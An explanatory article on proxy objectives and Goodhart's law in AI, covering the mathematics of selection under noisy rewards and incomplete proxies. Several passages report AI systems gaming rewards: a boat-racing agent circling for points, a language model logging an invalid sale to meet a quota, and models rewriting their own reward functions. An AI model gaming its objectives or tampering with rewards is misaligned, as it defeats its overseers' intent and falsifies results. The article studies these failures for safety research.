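# Proxy objectives in AI: why easy-to-optimise measures diverge from goals, and what security metrics show about reward design

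## Goals, measures and reward functions

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of a goal they cannot measure or write down directly. A school that wants its pupils to learn tries to raise their exam marks. A company that wants its network to withstand attackers tries to reduce the number of known flaws in its software. The goal, which AI researchers often call the true objective, is what people actually want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is usually a fair indicator of the goal when someone picks it, but the two diverge as people or machines work hard to improve the proxy.

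Proxies matter in AI because many AI systems learn by maximising a number. A reward function supplies that number by scoring what the system does, and training adjusts the system to raise the score. A security metric is a number that people take as evidence of how well a computer system resists attack. Managers and auditors mostly use such metrics to judge existing systems, whereas training uses the reward directly to change the system, step after step, without anyone deciding each time whether the gain was worthwhile.

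### Why anyone settles for a measure

Often a goal is too expensive to check, takes too long to become apparent, or cannot be observed at all. A network's resistance to attack, for instance, becomes apparent only when someone capable attacks it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit their rewards, describes human preferences as expensive, noisy and hard to observe, and gives this as the reason developers train language models on substitutes.

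A machine learning algorithm also needs a mathematical expression to work on. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) points out that this forces designers to write down a simplified version of what they want. For example, if a robot has to move a mug across a room within a certain time and without breaking anything, the designer might write an expression that rewards distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. Rudner and Toner call everything the designer wants the ideal specification and the written expression the design specification. What the robot then does is the revealed specification, which may match neither.

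Proxies can still work well, as they have in image classification. The designer wants the classifier to label any picture correctly, but specifies that it should make few errors on a particular set of labelled pictures. Rudner and Toner observe that many of the tasks on which machine learning advanced fastest in the 2010s were ones where a good-enough proxy was fairly easy to find.

The reward function does its work inside a loop, and the loop defines reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. The learning system, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, the reward function returns a number, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. If $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and an episode lasts $m$ steps, training searches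 for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m]$$

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the loop with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward at each step, $R_t$, is the number of diamonds in a marked area minus the number of rocks in it. The designer's purpose enters the formula only through $R_t$. Everitt and colleagues drop the standard assumption that a designer can assign rewards so that maximising them amounts to doing the task. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives.

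Even a goal that a designer can state exactly may make a poor training reward. A reward for winning a race is sparse, meaning that it stays at zero until the agent wins, so an untrained agent that never wins gets no information about which of its moves were good. Designers often make the reward dense by adding points along the way. This is called reward shaping, and the added points are also proxies.

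How much harm a flawed proxy does depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard, or over how many options, something is maximising it. Training over millions of steps applies far more pressure than picking the better of two policies. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) notes that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. A reward function that worked well with one learner can therefore fail with a more capable one.

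### The boat that did not finish the race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The proxy was the game's score. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for getting round the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress towards the finish.

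The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Points could diverge from progress because the targets came back, so a boat could collect points indefinitely without moving down the course. If each target had given points only once, a boat seeking more points would eventually have had to move on. People playing the game rarely exposed this flaw because, as Clark and Amodei remark, the vast majority of humans would try to complete the course. Score and progress went together for players who already meant to finish, but nothing in the agent's reward gave it that aim. The players' ordinary behaviour is an example of a reference policy, the behaviour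 on which a proxy looked sound before anyone began to optimise it.

The learning algorithm did not malfunction either, and the result was a failure only for someone who wanted a boat race. Krakovna and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and by 2020 they had collected around 60 cases. The more common term today is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a reward by a route that does not serve the goal. They observe that someone testing learning algorithms could count such a case as a success, since the agent found a new way to achieve its objective.

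They trace the boat's circling to a shaping reward, the points awarded along the way, but a designer can also make a mistake when describing the final outcome itself. In another of their cases, an agent was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

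Current language models also game proxies in office tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers eight settings for models that reason at length before they answer. In one of them, a model meets its sales quota by logging an invalid sale. The quota is part of the model's task, and the study examines how models behave after training, so a proxy can cause harm in an instruction as well as in a reward function.

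### What Goodhart said, and who else said it

People had this problem with other people well before they had it with machines. AI researchers usually call it Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to the law is in one of the papers Goodhart gave at the bank's Sydney conference in July 1975.

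Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so in the early 1970s they began to set targets for the quantity of money. Money has several definitions, and each country chose the one that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart's first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), grants that the oil shock and other upheavals would have weakened them anyway. But to Goodhart the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities that governments had picked as targets. This prompted the remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart meant it as "a humorous, throwaway line", and says that it rested on limited observation without deeper analysis.

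Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place while the data were accumulating. When the authorities change how they use the numbers, those conditions change too. The boat race fits this reading fairly well, because score was correlated with progress as long as the players were people who wanted to finish.

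The version that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less examiners can learn from it about individual students. Strathern's sentence is catchier than Goodhart's and also stronger, since it drops "tend to". Goodhart's wording is the safer guide, because imperfect proxies often work well, as Clark and Amodei themselves say.

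The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion independently and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), before Goodhart. Campbell thought that the more a society relies on a statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the statistic, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value when the score becomes the aim of the teaching.

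A third version appeared in 1975, when the management scholar Steven Kerr published an article about organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. The updated text, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained loudly and overpaid customers mostly kept quiet, so the measure rarely caught overpayments. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blames such arrangements partly on managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and partly on some parts of a job being much easier to see than others.

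Boettger and Greer (1994) dispute Kerr's diagnosis in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks foolish may be a deliberate way to pursue both. A gap between a reward and an official aim is therefore not enough to show that the reward is a bad proxy, since the official aim may be an incomplete statement of the goal.

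In most of these cases, people had something at stake and changed their behaviour to suit the measure. The boat had no stake, and training kept whatever behaviour raised the score. Goodhart's law as AI researchers use it is therefore broader than the economists' version. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts it into four mechanisms, only some of which need anyone to react to being measured.

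### Two failures that a better reward would not fix

Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. The three are closely related, but it helps to distinguish them because they need different fixes.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and was apparently easier to learn.

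The CoinRun agent also followed a proxy, but the proxy was in its trained policy and the designer never wrote it down. The two cases differ in reward, since the circling boat scored very well on its reward function and the CoinRun agent scored badly on its. The CoinRun agent's error would therefore have lowered its reward during training if any level had put the coin out of place. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, whereas extra levels in the boat race would not have taught the agent to finish as long as circling the lagoon scored higher.

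The aims that systems learn also follow patterns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects that they had never had to choose between. The agents' choices tended to depend more on shape than on colour, and preferences from a first round of training persisted after a second round with a different target.

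Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues define it to exclude gaming a reward function, and they divide it into altering the function and altering the information that reaches it. They cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough agent could in principle use the bug to set its score directly. The boat, by contrast, hit its targets, and the game counted them correctly under rules the agent never changed. An agent that rewrites its score can defeat even a perfect reward function, so preventing tampering requires protecting the system that runs the function or removing the agent's incentive to interfere with it.

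Evidence of tampering by language models is limited so far. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rewrote their own reward functions, but in fewer than 1 percent of trials and after artificial training on tasks that were increasingly easy to game.

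## How choosing the highest score selects for error

The flaw in CoastRunners was that the targets came back, and someone reading the game's rules could have spotted it. A proxy can also diverge from its goal without a flaw of that kind, because choosing the highest score tends to choose a large error as well. The simplest model writes the proxy $M$ as the goal $G$ plus an error $X$:

$$M = G + X$$

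Suppose the errors in the scores average zero, so that scores match real values on average across all the options. The top-scoring option is still usually worth less than its score, because it probably came first partly by being good and partly by being overrated.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which discusses decision analysts who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who acts on it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 alternatives, the expected disappointment rises to about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat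 It*.

The curse weakens as the true values of the alternatives move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The analyst picks the best alternative 73 percent of the time in the first case and 98 percent in the second. Because of a simulation error, the original article understated the curse, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.

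An option can be a good choice even if its estimate is inflated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the mistake is taking the winner's estimate at face value. If every estimate is equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the top scorer is still the best choice on the available evidence.

Choosing the highest estimate leads to bad choices when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on AI alignment theory, imagines five actions worth \$10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of \$2, and five that would each lose \$20, whose estimates have a standard deviation of \$100. One of the losing actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the true values,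 which pulls the noisiest estimates down the most. The Arbital article argues that this assumes a correct prior and correct variances, and that a wide enough search will find the places where they are wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that does harm of size $e$, measured with normal noise of standard deviation $e$. The change tests as an improvement about one time in six. When it does, the measurement overstates its effect by about $1.53e$ on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about $0.5e$.

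### The numbers when error is normal

Let goal and error be independent standard normals, so that half of the variation in scores is real. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal averages about 3.24, so the best of 1,000 options scores about $3.24 \times 1.41 = 4.6$. The expected goal value of an option with score $m$ is

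$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\, m = \frac{m}{2}$$

About 2.3 of the winning score is therefore real value, and the other 2.3 is error.

| Options compared | Average top score | Real value | Error | Best value on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Going from a thousand options to a million increases both the overestimate and the real value by about half. In both rows, selecting on the noisy proxy achieves about 30 percent less gain than selecting on the goal directly, which is shown in the last column. Choosing from more options never makes the outcome worse.

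### Best-of-n sampling

Language model developers call this procedure best-of-n sampling. The model produces $n$ answers to the same prompt, a proxy scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI calls it perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers worked better than using a model trained by reinforcement learning.

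Best-of-n also gives a clean measure of optimisation pressure. Let $Q$ be the distribution of answers the model ordinarily gives, which here is the reference policy, and $P$ the distribution after selection. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far $P$ has moved from $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If someone simply kept answers from the top 1 percent, it would be $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n it comes to

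$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 1,000 answers is thus 5.9 nats from the model's ordinary behaviour, and the best of a million is 12.8 nats from it. OpenAI notes that reaching 10 nats takes an $n$ of about 60,000, which makes the method suitable only for modest amounts of optimisation. The formula is exact for continuous distributions, but a language model can give the same answer twice, so *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound on the true divergence.

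### When error has a heavy tail

The reassuring result for normal error depends on the error's tail, the part of the distribution that describes rare, extreme values. A normal distribution has a light tail, so values many standard deviations from the mean almost never occur. They are far more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$.

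If goal value and error are both standard normal, an option that scores 20 most likely has a goal value of 10 and an error of 10. That combination is $e^{100}$ times more probable than a goal value of zero and an error of 20. If the density of the error instead follows a power law, falling as $x^{-3.5}$, an error of 20 is only about 11 times rarer than an error of 10, while a goal value of 10 is still $e^{50}$ times rarer than a value near zero. Almost every option that scores 20 will then have an ordinary goal value and a huge error.

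In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse a case in which the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it, with a density falling as $x^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ above 3. As selection tightens, the goal's average value rises and then falls back to what it would have been without selection.

For example, if $\beta$ is 3.5 and the smallest possible error is 0.01, score and goal have a correlation of 0.999 across all options, so the proxy looks almost perfect. Errors are never negative here, which shifts all the scores up but does not affect the argument.

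| Options kept | Lowest score kept | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| All | – | 0.50 |
| Top 1 in 150 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Top 1 in 4,900 | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| Top 1 in 230,000 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Top 1 in 4.2 million | 5 | 0.55 |

The goal cannot exceed 1, so a score of 5 has to be mostly error. To score at least 5, a perfect option needs an error of at least 4 and a worthless one needs an error of at least 5. Errors of at least 5 are only about 1.7 times rarer than errors of at least 4, so a score this high barely distinguishes good options from bad ones.

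El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection. If $\rho$ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal, keeping a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14 percent. In the example above, it is 5 percent, which is somewhat too early to stop because the goal peaks near the top 1.4 percent.

When the error has an exponential tail, which falls between the light and heavy cases, the goal rises to a plateau and stays there. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the full pattern for best-of-n when the goal is bounded and the error is independent. As $n$ grows, the goal rises to its maximum with normal error, rises to a level between its average and maximum with exponential-type error, and returns to its average with heavy-tailed error.

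Choosing the highest score can still work when the error is heavy-tailed, because the goal may have a heavy tail too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between the proxy and the goal approaches one among the top options. An extreme score is then more likely to come from an extremely good option than from an extreme error.

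### When error depends on the goal

It is a strong assumption that a proxy's error is independent of the goal. The proxy may misjudge bad options more erratically than good ones, or it may omit something people value, so its error depends on what it omits. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption and study the goal's value among options whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. They define no Goodhart effect as the case where the goal approaches its maximum and stays positively correlated with the proxy. The effect is benign if the goal still approaches its maximum but the correlation fades to zero, weak if the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal approaches its minimum.

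Their first theorem covers a goal and error that are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. If $a > b$, the average goal above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

The goal therefore grows without limit, whatever the covariance, so the effect is benign even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options goes to zero. The condition on the variances matters because it guarantees that $a + c$ is positive. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction equals $-0.25$ and harder selection drives the goal down, even though every variable is normally distributed.

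In the second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selecting on the proxy then drives the goal to zero, its minimum, which is the strong effect. At high thresholds $m$, the average goal falls roughly as $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $b$ is now the rate at which the error's density falls. With $\eta = 1$ and $b = 3$, a threshold of 100 leaves an average goal of about 0.0001. A larger $b$ means a lighter tail, but here it makes the goal fall faster, the reverse of what the independent case might suggest, because the outcome depends on how goal and error are linked as well as on the tail.

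El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an effect strong if further selection harms the goal. Their power-law example meets this definition but is only weak under Majka and El-Mhamdi's, because the goal returns to its average rather than its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error depends on the goal and selection drives the goal down without limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tails are heaviest for the worst options.

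Even normally distributed error can do harm if its spread varies. Gui and colleagues prove that when the goal is bounded and the spread of the error depends on the goal's value, best-of-n ends up at whichever goal value has the largest spread. If bad answers get the most erratic scores, best-of-n does worse than picking at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly finds that, for problems with checkable answers, the outcome depends on whether correct or incorrect answers have the heavier upper tail of scores.

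### Why a penalty on drift may not help

Developers who train language models on human judgements usually try to limit such damage with a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's judgements and supplies the reward. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[M] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a policy close to the starting model will stay where the reward model is accurate.

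Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that keeping a policy close to the starting model in KL divergence guarantees very little if that model's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean. For any target reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy meets both. The proof does not assume that goal and error are independent, and it applies to language models because their reward depends only on the finished text.

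The construction adds a small amount to the probability of very high rewards. Suppose that the starting model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for $t$ of at least 1. A new policy could behave almost identically but earn more than a million once in 100,000 answers, instead of once in $10^{18}$. This raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. If the extra reward is all error, the policy is no better than the starting model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

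With a light tail, by contrast, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward. Kwa and colleagues show further that if goal and error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty makes the goal grow without limit. They prove a parallel pair of results for plain selection above a threshold, again assuming independence:

- The average goal returns to its unselected value if it has a finite mean and the error is subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than the goal's.
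- The average goal grows without limit if it has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the error's tail falls faster than any exponential.

The catastrophic policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, possibly along with progress toward the goal. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards but found little to exploit. Using the best sequence 1 percent of the time would require over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

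Light tails do not rule out failure, though, because other researchers have measured reward models that fail under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to dependence between error and goal, and give an example. The goal is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of the goal and has a light tail. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from options in the middle range, so extreme selection leaves the average goal value of the selected options no higher than 1.

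In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence penalty with Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy much more for making a very rare answer common. The policy above with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 18. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. This condition covers some heavy tails but not power laws. The limit restricts how much a policy can gain from error, but does not ensure that the reward it earns reflects the goal.

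Capping the reward itself would also rule out the catastrophic case. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort a goal that really is heavy-tailed. For instance, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Which kinds of Goodhart's law this covers

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four Goodhart mechanisms, and the example with normal error fully covers one of them, regressional Goodhart. In this mechanism, which is the optimiser's curse, selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. They consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

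In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Wind speed, for example, rises regularly with height only up to a certain layer of the atmosphere. The boat's circling fits this description, since ordinary players stayed where score tracked progress. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

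The heavy-tailed and dependent examples reproduce the extremal pattern, but only because they specify the whole distribution in advance. In practice, nobody knows what the tail looks like until selection reaches it. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect on best-of-n until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$, so a curve that is still rising at 100 samples may not still be rising at 10,000. In public sets of 32 answers per prompt, they found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation, which is mildly reassuring for small $n$.

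The calculations don't cover the other two mechanisms because they assume that selection doesn't change the options or their scores. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by altering them. With language models, someone might make answers longer because good answers tend to be long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that length and quality may both come from informativeness, in which case making an answer longer doesn't in itself improve it.

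In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own aims exploit the proxy, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Someone trying to be overrated will not produce errors that average zero, and may change tactics once the measure changes. A statistical model of error fitted before anyone responds to the measure can therefore badly underestimate the damage.

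## What happens to everything the measure leaves out

A proxy can do harm even when it is measured without error, because improving what it counts uses resources that other things need. A university department can count its staff's publications exactly, but if it rewards nothing else, staff with limited time will publish more by putting less work into making each paper original. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them.

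### A model with floors and a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world as a list of $n$ features, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and people want more of each. Each feature has a lowest possible value, its floor $b_i$. A cost function $c$ represents limited resources, so a state is feasible only if $c(s) \le 0$ and no feature is below its floor. The goal $u$ and the cost $c$ depend on all $n$ features, while the proxy $\hat u$ depends on only some of them. All three functions are continuous and strictly increasing in every feature they depend on, so increasing any feature raises the cost.

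In their example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety, and how well the community is doing. The goal is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If the minimum for each is zero, the best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers leave out variety and the community because they are hard to measure, and maximise only revenue plus engagement, the feed has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

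Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with any proxy of this kind. If optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every uncounted feature is at its floor. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a state maximises the proxy while some uncounted feature $k$ is above its floor.
2. Lower $k$ slightly, keeping it above the floor. The proxy stays the same because it does not depend on $k$, but the cost falls.
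3. Since the cost function is continuous, the saving pays for a small increase in some counted feature $j$.
4. That increase raises the proxy, so the original state did not maximise it.

The second step requires that lowering $k$ frees some resources. If two features together need only as many resources as the higher one alone, lowering the other frees nothing, and maximising the proxy need not reduce it. The theorem therefore applies where features compete for resources, and can fail where work on a counted feature also improves an uncounted one without using more resources.

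Sven Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof does not require the goal to rise with every feature, so it also covers a proxy that shares no features with the goal. Someone might care only about $x$ but maximise $y$ because the two usually go together. If $x$ and $y$ compete for resources, maximising $y$ drives $x$ to its minimum, and the correlation breaks down even though both were measured correctly.

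### When the minimum is bad

Neth sets out the argument against maximising a proxy as follows:

1. Maximising the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its minimum.
2. It is bad if every uncounted feature is at its minimum.
3. Therefore, maximising the proxy is bad.

The theorem establishes the first premise but not the second. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the minimised state "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose $x + y$ can be at most 5, the goal is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. A unit of $y$ uses as much of the limit as a unit of $x$ but adds twice as much to the goal, so putting everything into $y$ maximises both the proxy and the goal.

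Neth's main example has a different result. Let $x$ be happiness and $y$ beauty, both with a floor of zero, and let the limit be

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The goal, $x + y$, reaches its maximum of 6.64 when both features are about 3.32. If beauty, $y$, is hard to measure and the proxy is just $x$, maximising the proxy pushes $y$ to zero and $x$ to $\log_2 19$, or about 4.25. The goal is then also about 4.25, which is an improvement only if it started lower.

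| Starting point $(x, y)$ | Goal at start | Goal after raising $x$ as far as possible with $y$ unchanged | Goal when the proxy is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

From either point, an optimiser can at first raise happiness without reducing beauty, because neither point uses the whole budget. From (2, 2), this raises $x$ to 4 and the goal to 6. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness then means losing both remaining units of beauty. The essay *Constructing Goodhart* explains that gains without a loss elsewhere may be rare, because if people make easy improvements whenever they find them, most systems will already be at a point where improving one thing worsens another.

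The theorem does not guarantee the initial rise either, because it describes where optimisation ends and assumes nothing about the route or speed. An optimiser could discard all the beauty first and raise happiness afterwards, so the goal would fall from the start.

### Three conditions for harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness to identify when maximising a proxy must eventually do harm. Compactness holds if, ignoring the floors, the set of states that stay within the resource limit and reach at least a given level of the goal is closed and bounded for every such level. Moving far enough in any direction then either exceeds the resource limit or brings the goal below that level.

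Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness is equivalent to a guarantee of harm. The guarantee is that, for any level of the goal, however low, maximising an incomplete proxy eventually lowers the goal to that level or below if an uncounted feature has a low enough floor. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness. If the floor for beauty were −10 instead of zero, maximising happiness would lower the goal to about −5.7.

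Neth argues that Compactness is too weak because of this proviso about floors. With the floor at zero, Compactness still holds, but someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off.

Neth also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it rules out any goal with a lower bound. If a goal's value cannot fall below some level, every feasible state is at least that good. With the floors ignored, those states extend downwards forever, so the set is unbounded and Compactness fails. For example, replacing $x + y$ with $1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$ keeps every value between 0 and 1 without changing how states rank. Maximising happiness still leads to the same inferior state, but Compactness no longer holds.

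Neth proposes two other conditions that take the actual floors into account. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state that maximises the goal has at least one uncounted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts all of these features at their floors, so doing so cannot also maximise the goal. Actual Balance holds if some uncounted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing.

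The happiness and beauty example satisfies Minimal Balance from any starting point. It satisfies Actual Balance from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a goal value above 4.25. It does not satisfy Actual Balance from (2, 2). Both conditions also assume less about the goal than Compactness does. Neither needs a numerical scale for how good things are, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than the present one.

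Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the hard part is deciding whether it holds in a given case. Neth thinks it is plausible when a feature the measure leaves out contributes a lot to the goal. For example, a department whose papers have some significance today would do worse research if that significance fell to its minimum, however many papers it published.

Actual Balance is also stricter than necessary. Suppose the content feed starts with 4 of each feature, for a total of 16. A feed that neglected only variety, or only the community, could still reach 17.3 by dividing the budget among the other three features. Actual Balance therefore fails, but maximising revenue plus engagement still lowers the total to 14.1, because it sacrifices both uncounted features, variety and community.

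### How much a proxy costs

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Let $s^*$ be the state that maximises the proxy and $s_0$ the starting state. Ideal proxy loss compares the proxy with the best feasible outcome, and actual proxy loss compares it with doing nothing:

$$\ell_1 = \max_{s} u(s) - u(s^*) \qquad\qquad \ell_2 = u(s_0) - u(s^*)$$

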